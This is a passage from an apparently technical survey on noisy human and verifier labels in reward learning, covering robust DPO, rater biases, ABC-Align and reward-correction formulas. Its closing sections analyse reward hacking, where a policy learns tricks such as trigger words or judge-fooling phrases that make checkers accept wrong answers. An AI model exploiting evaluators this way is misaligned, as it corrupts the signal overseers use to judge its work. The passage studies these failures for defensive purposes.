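$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(h)+\varepsilon\,L(-h).$$

The label-smoothed loss is smallest when the model prefers the recorded choice with probability $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a single label can't push the reward gap beyond 2.2.

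Smoothing makes the reward more cautious but doesn't undo any flipped labels. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published in 2024, is meant to undo them on average. As Frankel, Zhu and colleagues note in *ABC-Align* (2026), it assumes a known flip rate that is the same in both directions. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the gap is

$$h=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

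We want a combination $aL(h)+bL(-h)$ whose average over random flips equals the loss on the correct label. A recorded label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the weights have to satisfy $(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b=1$ and $\varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)b=0$. Solving these gives

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(h)-\varepsilon\,L(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Smoothing adds a fraction of the loss computed with the label reversed, whereas robust DPO subtracts a fraction of it. If a share $p$ of the recorded labels favors a response, robust DPO fits a preference of $(p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. In the earlier example, where 10% of clicks are slips ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), the formula turns summary A's recorded share of 74% back into 80%.

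Robust DPO also restores biases that noise has weakened. Attentive raters who give longer summaries a bonus of 0.5 choose the longer of two equally good summaries 62% of the time. If 10% of clicks are mistakes, this falls to 60%, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.4. Robust DPO brings the bonus back to 0.5. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the restored bonus multiplies the odds of a longer summary by about 150 instead of 53. Small differences in quality shrink and recover in the same proportion, so neither smoothing nor robust DPO changes the balance between length and quality.

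Assuming a single flip rate can also make the fitted rewards worse if error rates differ across pairs. Suppose the worse summary is longer in a fifth of the pairs, and raters err on 60% of those pairs but only 10% of the others. The average error rate is then 20%. Setting $\varepsilon=0.2$ lowers the fitted preference for the better summary from 40% to 33% in the pairs where the worse summary is longer. In the other pairs, the fitted preference would have to exceed 100% to match the data, so minimizing the loss increases the reward gap without limit.

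### When most raters are wrong

Five independent raters who each err 10% of the time produce a wrong majority in only 0.9% of cases. Now suppose that a bias makes each of them err 60% of the time. At least three of the five are then wrong with probability

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+5(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5=0.68.$$

More raters make the second case worse.

| Number of raters | Wrong majority if each errs 10% | Wrong majority if each errs 60% |
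|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 68% |
| 25 | Almost never | 85% |
| 101 | Almost never | 98% |

Even careful raters can choose the worse summary 60% of the time. This happens if the other summary is better by 0.5 but the worse one gets a length bonus of 0.9.

Majority voting also exaggerates a weak bias. When two summaries are equally good and raters choose the longer one 62% of the time, the majority of five chooses it 72% of the time. A reward model that fits the majority labels gives length a bonus of 0.95 instead of 0.5. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, this raises the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the longer summary from about 150 to about 13,000. The rewards for small quality differences grow in the same proportion, so the policy moves much further toward both quality and length. Developers can avoid this by training on the share of votes instead of the winner.

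The 50% threshold also applies when a model relabels its own training data. Consider 1,000 pairs in which the shorter summary is better, and suppose raters chose the longer one 600 times. A reward model that can recognize such pairs learns to predict the longer summary with a probability of 60%. The 400 correct labels then have a higher loss (0.92) than the 600 wrong ones (0.51). Flipping every label to which the model gives less than 50% makes all 1,000 labels wrong, while dropping those labels leaves only the 600 wrong ones. If raters had been wrong only 400 times, either method would have removed every error. In both cases the model would agree with all the remaining labels, so a developer couldn't tell from that agreement whether the labels were correct.

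A stricter cutoff reduces this risk. A method that flips only labels with a predicted probability below 10% would change nothing in this example. But if 95% of raters share a bias, the method would still flip the 5% of labels that are correct.

### Patterned errors in simulated robots

Few experiments have compared denoising on random and patterned errors. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) did so in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, training simulated robots from comparisons between short clips of movement. A scripted teacher that knew the true reward labeled the clips, and the researchers then flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. Three tasks involved running or walking (HalfCheetah, Walker and Quadruped), and three involved a robot arm (Sweep Into, Hammer and Button Press).

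Li and colleagues compared RIME, a denoising method, with PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, which have no explicit denoising, using five runs per setting. RIME keeps a label if its KL divergence from the reward model's prediction is low, and otherwise may flip it. When the label is a definite choice, this divergence is the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that choice.

Under uniform noise, every label was equally likely to flip, while under feature-dependent noise, the flips depended on properties of the two clips. The table shows how often RIME had the highest mean return (the average total true reward per episode). For the encoder-based noise types and the last type, the researchers compared the methods only on the running and walking tasks.

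| Pairs with wrong labels | RIME best of four |
|---|---|
| Random pairs (uniform noise) | 18 of 24 settings |
| Clips with very different joint torques or arm movements | 22 of 24 |
| Physically similar clips | 14 of 24 |
| Clips that a trained encoder represents similarly | 7 of 12 |
| Clips that the reward model scores almost equally | 13 of 24 |
| Physically similar clips with almost equal scores | 10 of 24 |
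| Clips with similar encodings and almost equal scores | 4 of 12 |
| Clips with very different torques but almost equal scores | 2 of 12 |

Li and colleagues write that methods without denoising can outperform RIME in the majority of settings, but their tables don't support this overall. RIME was best in 72 of the 132 settings with feature-dependent noise. They also report that RIME fell short of the best method in 94% of cases for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for Quadruped, but the returns in their tables give 86%, 46% and 29%. To count as best, RIME also has to beat three rivals at once. In one-to-one comparisons on the running and walking tasks, it beat PEBBLE in 54 of 84 settings and RUNE in 51.

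Still, RIME's advantage was clearly smaller than with uniform noise, and it depended on where the errors were. The next table gives mean returns at a noise rate of 30%. Each cell lists RIME's return first, then the best return among the other three methods.

| Task | Random pairs | Very different torques or arm movements | Almost equal scores | Similar clips, almost equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
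| HalfCheetah | 473 / 466 | 440 / 370 | 182 / 413 | 295 / 514 |
| Walker | 363 / 535 | 625 / 379 | 498 / 280 | 369 / 391 |
| Quadruped | 313 / 139 | 216 / 127 | 195 / 148 | 156 / 228 |
| Sweep Into | 1,718 / 179 | 3,897 / 342 | 1,618 / 78 | 385 / 590 |
| Hammer | 2,391 / 1,016 | 1,477 / 1,233 | 860 / 1,223 | 821 / 1,584 |
| Button Press | 2,782 / 709 | 3,477 / 451 | 865 / 639 | 1,124 / 1,027 |

Denoising helped in every task when the errors fell on clips with very different torques or arm movements. Li and colleagues suggest that such errors are easy to detect because they share an obvious feature. When the reward model gives both clips almost the same score, a wrong label has about the same loss as a correct one, so RIME has little basis for telling them apart. At a 40% noise rate, errors on similar clips with almost equal scores reduced RIME's return in HalfCheetah to 0.04, while PEBBLE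 still reached 280.

Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. With 20% noise on almost equal scores in HalfCheetah, RIME averaged 455 and RUNE 613, but both had a standard deviation of about 140 between runs. SURF, which uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, often had the lowest returns. Li and colleagues suspect that self-labeling amplifies errors, as it should under the threshold argument when the error rate exceeds 50%. But SURF also did worst with uniform noise in the running and walking tasks, so it may suit those tasks less well.

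A high error rate can be almost harmless if the errors are on unimportant choices. In a pole-balancing task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that judged images gave wrong labels 45.8% of the time. The learner trained on those labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the Qwen model's mistakes involved nearly identical images, so they did not teach the learner to prefer a falling pole.

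Knowing where the errors were also helped. In Walker, the researchers left out the pairs of similar clips that were most likely to be mislabeled, which consistently beat RIME alone when they knew the noise rate. But they call this knowledge a strict assumption, and developers who know that much about their raters' errors may be able to correct them directly.

These experiments tested errors that are hard to detect, not a preference that labelers share. Li and colleagues' rules determined which comparisons the teacher got wrong, but weren't designed to make it favor a particular way of moving. A preference for length determines which comparisons labelers get wrong and also makes them favor longer responses. The reward model learns to predict this preference with some confidence, so the labels with high losses are the ones that contradict it, which makes this a harder case for RIME than any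 in the tables.

### Biases that raters share

Human preference data do contain such tendencies. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a widely used collection for training reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. Answers with technical jargon were preferred to answers without it 54.4% of the time.

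These percentages alone don't establish a bias, because formatted or technical answers may also be better. The researchers therefore made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs, with three judgments per pair.

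Four reward models trained on Skywork disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. On average, the five features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. But people liked lists about as much as the reward models did. If the true reward is what people want when they read carefully, the reward models' preference for jargon is an error, but their preference for lists may not be.

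A filter based on a reward model would make the jargon problem worse. The model scores technical answers higher, so comparisons in which a plain answer won have higher losses. The filter would therefore tend to remove the examples that could have corrected the model's bias toward jargon.

The conditions under which people work might also bias their labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress can change what raters prefer. They write the recorded preference as an average over rater states $s$:

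$$\bar p(y\succ y'\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y\mid s)-r(x,y'\mid s)\big)\big].$$

If raters' states vary around a stable preference, their effects average out like other noise, but the effect of a persistently common state remains even when raters work independently. Suppose rested raters are indifferent between a soothing answer and a plain one, but distressed raters choose the soothing answer 70% of the time. If half of the raters are distressed, the group chooses the soothing answer 60% of the time on average, and a majority vote among many raters nearly always favors it.

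Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and an audit plan, and have not measured an effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with less from people who rank answers. Testing the hypothesis would require records that datasets usually lack, such as what a rater saw earlier and how long she had been working.

Quality checks on raters can miss these biases too. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares monitoring raters by their agreement with an expert and by their consistency with themselves. It favors self-consistency because an expert check would penalize raters for legitimate differences in taste. A self-consistency check detects carelessness, since a rater who guesses agrees with herself only half the time. But a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and would pass,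 though a comparison with an expert who lacks that bias could catch her.

### Disagreement without a mistake

As Liu and colleagues point out, a preference comparison usually has no true label, unlike a photograph of a cat or a dog. If 70% of people want a direct answer and 30% want a cautious one, neither group is wrong. A majority vote of five raters favors the direct answer 84% of the time, and flipping every implausible label would raise that share to 100%. A reward model trained on the result would score cautious answers as simply worse, although 30% of people want them.

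Automatic tools can flag an implausibly large amount of data as mislabeled. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that finds likely label errors, on five preference datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
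| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues take these figures as estimates of the noise rate, but people probably weren't wrong about almost half of the SHP samples. The reward model may instead be unable to predict their preferences, or the preferences may really differ. The SHP figure may also be high because Pan and colleagues treat each response as a separate sample. A quite good response may be labeled as rejected because it lost to a better one, and then look mislabeled when compared with similar responses that won.

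In their review of earlier work, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe Gordon and colleagues' "jury learning", which keeps dissenting raters' perspectives instead of replacing them with a majority label. They also cite Davani and colleagues, who found that models of individual raters can outperform majority votes on subjective tasks. Keeping dissenting labels preserves minority preferences and any correct labels from a minority, but it also preserves careless labels. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

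### Adding comparisons that contradict a bias

A developer who knows which feature raters overvalue can create labels that target it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with counterfactual pairs. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the chosen answer as the preferred one. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model that adding jargon, for instance, doesn't make the rejected answer better than the chosen one.

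If formatted answers win 65.5 of 100 comparisons that differ in formatting, adding roughly 31 such pairs in which they lose might be enough to bring their share down to 50%. Adding more than that teaches the model to dislike formatting. The real number depends on how much the answers differ in quality, because when the losing answer is much worse, a reward model can already predict the loss from quality alone.

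After fine-tuning on the new pairs, the four reward models disagreed with the human majority less often overall, but the results varied by feature.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |
| Average | −6.9 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the fix, the reward models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery was weaker, but every new pair trained them against both. This is a reason to measure people's preference for a feature before training against it. The fix left the average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, almost unchanged. The researchers did not train a policy against the corrected models, so it isn't known whether the gains would survive optimization.

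Training on counterfactual pairs doesn't require new human labels, but making the pairs requires a model that can change one feature and leave the rest alone. The researchers hired online raters to check four features, which cost only about $300 in wages per feature (300 judgments at a dollar each). The more serious limitation is that developers have to name the bias in advance, so a preference that nobody has thought to test stays in the data.

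### Subtracting a labeler's bias

A small set of trusted labels can reveal a bias that nobody has identified. Suppose a language-model judge labels a large dataset and picks the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. Trusted raters pick the longer one 50% of the time on a sample of such pairs, so the developer can subtract 12 percentage points. With 400 pairs, the standard error of this difference is about 3.5 points. But if only one comparison in 20 involves the relevant feature, the developer needs 8,000 trusted labels for the same precision.

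ABC-Align, the method that Frankel and colleagues introduced in September 2026, applies this idea to the gradient, the direction in which each training step changes the model. Let $g_n$ be the gradient from $n$ trusted labels, $g_n^f$ the gradient from the judge's labels on the same examples, and $g_N^f$ the gradient from the judge's labels on a much larger set of $N$ examples. The method combines them as

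$$\hat g=g_n^f+a\,(g_n-g_n^f)+b\,(g_N^f-g_n^f).$$

With $a=b=1$, the combination is the judge's gradient on the large set plus the average correction measured on the trusted set. The last term averages to zero, so $b$ affects only the noise. If the judge's gradient has bias $B$, the combination has bias $(1-a)B$.

Earlier methods of this kind set $a=1$ to remove the whole bias. But the correction is noisy when $n$ is small, so ABC-Align accepts some bias in return for less noise. For very large $N$, the expected squared error is smallest at

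$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n},$$

where $S$ is the variance in the trusted gradients that the judge's gradients can't explain. The table works this out for $B=0.2$ and $S=1$.

| Trusted labels per step | Share of the bias left | Squared error | Squared error with $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 0.033 | 0.200 |
| 50 | 33% | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 500 | 5% | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |

This trade is sensible for a single step, but over many steps the noise averages out while the bias remains. Frankel and colleagues note that this bias keeps the method's error bound from shrinking to zero, and they describe a variant that gradually removes it. That variant, or $a=1$, may be better for a reward that a policy will optimize heavily.

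Most of the experiments flipped preference labels at random. With trusted labels for 1% of the data and a judge that erred on 20% of the rest, a 3-billion-parameter reward model reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for the best earlier method and 64% for the trusted labels alone. One experiment instead used weaker reward models as judges, whose errors depended on length and formatting. The next table gives the accuracy of the trained reward model when 5% of the data had trusted labels.

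| Judge's agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Correction with $a=1$ | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels did harm once the judge agreed with people only two thirds of the time, while both corrected methods still performed well. The judge in the last row had a randomly initialized output layer and agreed with people no more often than chance. Its labels therefore carried little information about people's preferences, yet ABC-Align did 5 points better than the trusted labels alone. Some of ABC-Align's advantage probably comes from steadier training rather than from correcting the judge's bias.

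The method also improved DPO and reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. With DPO, it reached 72% accuracy on new comparisons when 5% of the data had trusted labels, while training on trusted labels alone reached 68% when they made up 30% of the data. Each step processes $N+2n$ examples instead of $N+n$, which adds about 1% more computation if the judge labels a hundred times as many examples as people do. The main burden is collecting the trusted labels, which numbered from about 780 to 7,800 in the reward-model experiments with random flips.

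Those labels also limit what ABC-Align can correct. It moves the judge toward the trusted raters, so it leaves in place any bias they share with the judge and any false belief a policy has given them both. The trusted labels in the reward-model experiments came from a Skywork dataset, and Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that the preferred answers in Skywork data tend to contain more lists and jargon. If the same is true of these labels, ABC-Align would have trained the reward model to prefer lists and jargon too. Readers could not detect this from the accuracy figures, because the test comparisons came from the same dataset.

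## Correcting the reward for a known error rate

When a checker supplies the reward, developers can correct for its mistakes without knowing which answers it misjudged. They measure how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, then adjust all the rewards so that the errors cancel on average. This works if the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. If it also depends on the problem or on how the answer is written, the adjusted rewards can still favor wrong answers.

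### The backward correction

With random errors, the average observed reward is $\mathrm{FPR}+J\,r^*$, where $r^*$ is the true reward and $J=1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}$ is Youden's index. Solving for the true reward suggests replacing each observed reward $r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}}.$$

The average of the corrected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid r^*]=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}+J\,r^*-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}=r^*,$$

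so the correction is unbiased. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call it the backward correction. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, adapted the same formula from a 2013 method for training classifiers on mislabeled data.

A checker with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10% has $J=0.7$. The correction changes an observed reward of 1 to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and a reward of 0 to about −0.29. A correct answer passes 90% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. A wrong answer passes 20% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.

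Suppose the policy finds a trick that makes the checker accept a wrong answer every time. That answer also earns 1.14, more than a correct answer earns on average. This happens because the formula subtracts the average false-positive rate from every reward, while the false-positive rate for answers that use the trick is 100%.

### The forward correction

The backward correction amplifies randomness when $J$ is small. With an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 50%, for example, the two possible rewards become 6 and −4. Cai and colleagues also derive a forward correction, which needs only the FNR. It reweights each answer in the training step so that the average step points in the same direction as with a perfect checker.

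Weights of $\mathrm{FNR}$ for accepted answers and $\mathrm{FNR}-1$ for rejected ones have this property. The average weight of a correct answer is

$$(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,\mathrm{FNR}+\mathrm{FNR}\,(\mathrm{FNR}-1)=0,$$

and the average weight of a wrong answer is

$$\mathrm{FPR}\cdot\mathrm{FNR}+(1-\mathrm{FPR})(\mathrm{FNR}-1)=-J.$$

In the forward version, the FPR affects only how strongly training discourages wrong answers, so the developer doesn't need to know it. This version also doesn't divide by $J$, which fits Cai and colleagues' finding that it is more stable under heavy noise.

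| Answer | Average observed reward | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong answer | 0.2 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Correct answer | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer with a trick that always works | 1 | 1.14 | 0.1 |

The trick earns the highest reward in every column. As long as $J$ is positive, both corrections only shift and rescale the observed rewards, so they can't change which answer earns the most.

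### When normalization cancels the correction

GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, which cancels any shift or positive rescaling, so correcting the rewards beforehand has no effect. Gupta and Joshi note that the corrections therefore have to come after normalization.

El Mansouri and colleagues first use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average still cancels the correction's shift but not its stretch, so with $J=0.7$, every advantage becomes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as large. If the developer uses the same error rates for every problem, the correction changes the best policy under a KL penalty just as weakening the penalty by 30% would. This makes up for the signal lost to noise, but it also makes the trick more likely relative to a correct answer. At $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies those odds by 2.7 with the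 uncorrected reward and by 4.2 with the corrected one. Robust DPO has the same side effect on preference data, where it restores a length bias that noise had weakened.

For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of the true rewards and divide by that instead. In the example, this multiplies advantages by 1.4 on a problem the policy solves half the time and by 2.1 on one it solves a tenth of the time. Hard problems therefore gain influence, but every advantage keeps its sign.

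Mistakes in the estimated error rates also change only the scale if the estimated $J$ is positive, so a rough estimate is good enough. The assumption that all wrong answers have the same chance of passing matters much more.

### Gains when the noise fits the assumption

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction by randomly flipping rewards at known rates. The next table gives accuracy after training with Dr. GRPO. The first four rows cover school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and the last two cover the harder MATH benchmark.

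| Model | FPR, FNR | Correct rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy rewards, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30%, 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30%, 40% | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |

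The correction helped in every row, but in four of the six it recovered only part of the loss. In the last row, noise had barely reduced performance, so there was little to recover. In the third row, the corrected run scored more than 5 points higher than the run with correct rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. Another possible reason is that the correction strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, a change that might have helped the run with correct rewards too.

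They then replaced the artificial flips with real reward models. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers in them. One reward model accepted 2% of the wrong answers but rejected 39% of the correct ones. Correcting for these rates raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain with a real reward model. In programming, where another reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

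Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With ordinary GRPO, applying the backward correction without adjusting the standard deviation should change nothing. With one reward model, though, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the backward correction alone and 79.1% with the full method. El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop as evidence that both parts of the method are necessary, but a 3.7-point drop where their theory predicts none suggests that accuracy varies between runs by about as much as the method improves it.

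Cai and colleagues also report that both of their corrections improve on uncorrected training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction, when the checker rejected certain answer formats. With real checkers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method estimates the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that the rules reject.

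Real checkers may not fit the assumption behind these corrections. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined about 25,000 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model. The checker's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so averaging over eight answers reduced error only about as much as averaging over 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units but 0.47 for fractions. Xin cautions that some of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems. Correlated errors alone don't bias the corrected average, but they would be expected if the error rate varied by problem, in which case a single overall rate would misstate the rates for individual problems.

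### Wrong answer keys that match the model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key is an extreme case, because the checker then rejects every correct answer to that problem. Several earlier experiments had suggested that this hardly matters. In one of them, a model trained only on wrong keys came within 5% of the accuracy that it reached with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of those keys weren't wrong. (The research summary from Bridgewater, where Kang also works, appears to describe this study, so the two are not independent evidence.)

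The supposedly wrong keys were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had rejected. Zhu and Kang reviewed 20 by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had rejected an answer that matched the key but was written in a different form.

Zhu and Kang then rechecked the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each problem, a program compared them with the supposedly wrong key, and GPT-5 judged the cases where the program found no match. They inspected 100 of GPT-5's verdicts, added the mistakes they found to its instructions and repeated the process. They found no errors in the final sample of 100, which puts GPT-5's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Of the supposedly wrong keys, 16.4% were right. Removing them left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

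Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower when trained on these problems than when trained on correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME problems and 8.5 points on AMC problems (AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions). It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Using random numbers as keys lowered accuracy further and left the model worse than before training.

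Zhu and Kang attribute the loss to a feedback loop. The wrong keys came from the model's own answers, so it already tended to produce them. During training it received 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones, which reinforced its mistakes and gave it little incentive to try other solutions. Its answers also became less varied and its reasoning shorter. With several attempts per problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's.

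### Why the true error rate didn't help

Zhu and Kang next tested five modified training algorithms on data with 50% wrong keys. One was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which Zhu and Kang gave the true error rate. The other four were designed to reduce other biases or to stabilize training. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys. Zhu and Kang did not test the backward correction.

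For example, suppose half of the answer keys are wrong, and each wrong key is the model's most common wrong answer to that problem. Suppose also that this answer makes up 60% of the model's wrong answers to the problem, that the model solves problems with right and wrong keys equally often, and that the checker makes no other errors. The overall FPR is then 30% and the overall FNR is 50%. The next table shows what both corrections do when they use exactly these rates.

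| Answer | Observed reward | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct key | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct answer, wrong key | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Favorite mistake, correct key | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Favorite mistake, wrong key | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

On every problem with a wrong key, both methods still reward the mistake and penalize the correct answer, because the developer can know from the error rate how many keys are wrong but not which ones. The backward correction also increases the reward for the mistake, because it treats the errors as noise that has weakened the signal on every problem.

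The same thing happened with human mistakes. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 (62%) of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. One author corrected each faulty example and another checked the correction. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected versions, and evaluated them on a separately corrected test set.

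Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. With the forward correction, the gap was still 5.1 to 16.3 points, and one model did significantly worse than with ordinary GRPO. The loss in accuracy was fairly small given that most examples in the dataset contained errors. Some of the faulty queries may have been inactive keys, which the models never reproduced.

### Checking the labels again

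Rechecking the labels succeeded where reweighting failed because it adds new information about each example. The people who corrected BIRD looked at the question and the database, so they could tell which of two queries was right. Gupta and Joshi conclude that rechecking the labels is the only remedy shown to work for wrong answer keys.

A recheck replaces the old errors with those of the new checker. If the new checker errs on 5% of examples whatever the old label was, it lowers an error rate of 62% to 5% but raises one of 2% to 5%. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) shows both effects in a different setting, where a language model makes decisions with the help of stored past cases. A second model re-decided each stored case without seeing the recorded decision, which removed most of the effect of wrong records. But when all the records were right, rechecking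 changed 22% to 30% of the final decisions, compared with 15% when the researchers ran the original system again.

The new checker also has to make different mistakes from the old one. Yang and colleagues replace a suspect key with the policy's most common answer if that answer stays the same and becomes more frequent during training. This raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.6 points when the policy never produced the wrong keys and by 3.9 points when it did. Their theory assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong key. If the policy's most common answer is wrong, as in the example above, the method could replace a correct key with a wrong one.

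Even a good recheck may not improve the policy much if the errors did little harm, as with the weak test suites that Zhang studied.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

No experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey or since has shown that either correction works against false positives the policy can learn to trigger, and the algebra suggests that neither would.

The "python" checker in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task had an FNR of zero, so the forward correction would give accepted answers a weight of 0 and rejected ones a weight of −1. Imitation code with the trigger word would always get 0, while ordinary arithmetic would at first average −0.8, so training would still push the policy toward imitation code.

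The backward correction would do almost nothing at the start, because the trigger is rare and the measured FPR is low. Measuring the rate again later would not help either. Suppose the exploit has spread until the FPR is 80%, and the FNR is 10%. Accepted answers would earn 2 and rejected ones −8, a gap ten times as large as in the observed rewards. Once the FPR reaches 100%, the checker accepts everything, and no formula can recover the true reward from its verdicts.

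Rechecking can help with such errors, but only if it includes the answers that passed. Cai and colleagues recheck only rejected answers. TinyV, another method in Gupta and Joshi's survey, does the same with a small language model and gained 2.6 to 2.8 points. Both methods can recover correct answers in an unusual format, but neither would examine a successful exploit, because it has already passed. To catch one, the developer has to recheck a sample of accepted answers from the current policy, using a checker that the same trick doesn't fool.

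## When the policy acts on the evaluator

Remedies for noise depend on the evaluator's errors being stable, so that developers can measure them, average them out or subtract them. Once the policy acts on the evaluator, the error rate also depends on the policy's answers, which keep changing during training. An error rate measured before training then no longer applies, and evaluators that once made independent mistakes can all accept the same misleading answer. Rechecking answers with a new evaluator therefore helps only if they don't mislead that evaluator too.

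### Why measured error rates go out of date

Let $a(y)$ be the probability that an evaluator accepts a wrong answer $y$. The false-positive rate is the average of $a(y)$ over the wrong answers the policy gives. Training with a KL penalty of price $\beta$ multiplies the share of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{a(y)/\beta}$. Differentiating the average with respect to $1/\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{FPR}}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Var}\big(a(y)\mid y\text{ wrong}\big),$$

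where the variance runs over the policy's current wrong answers. Since a variance is never negative, more optimization never lowers the false-positive rate. The rate stays constant only if every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, which is what the corrections for known error rates assume.

Suppose the evaluator accepts 99% of the policy's wrong answers one time in ten and the other 1% every time.

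| β | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 11% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

The evaluator is the same in every row. The calculation applies to any exploitable error, including overrating responses that contain a certain word. Developers can test a fixed list of words, but they can't measure $a(y)$ for a deception that no model has yet produced.

Gupta and Joshi's survey contains some evidence of such shifts. One checker without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, although this compared different models and did not follow one through training. In another study, training judges to resist phrases known to fool them prevented all eight of the collapses that researchers had seen in training. A new search then found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

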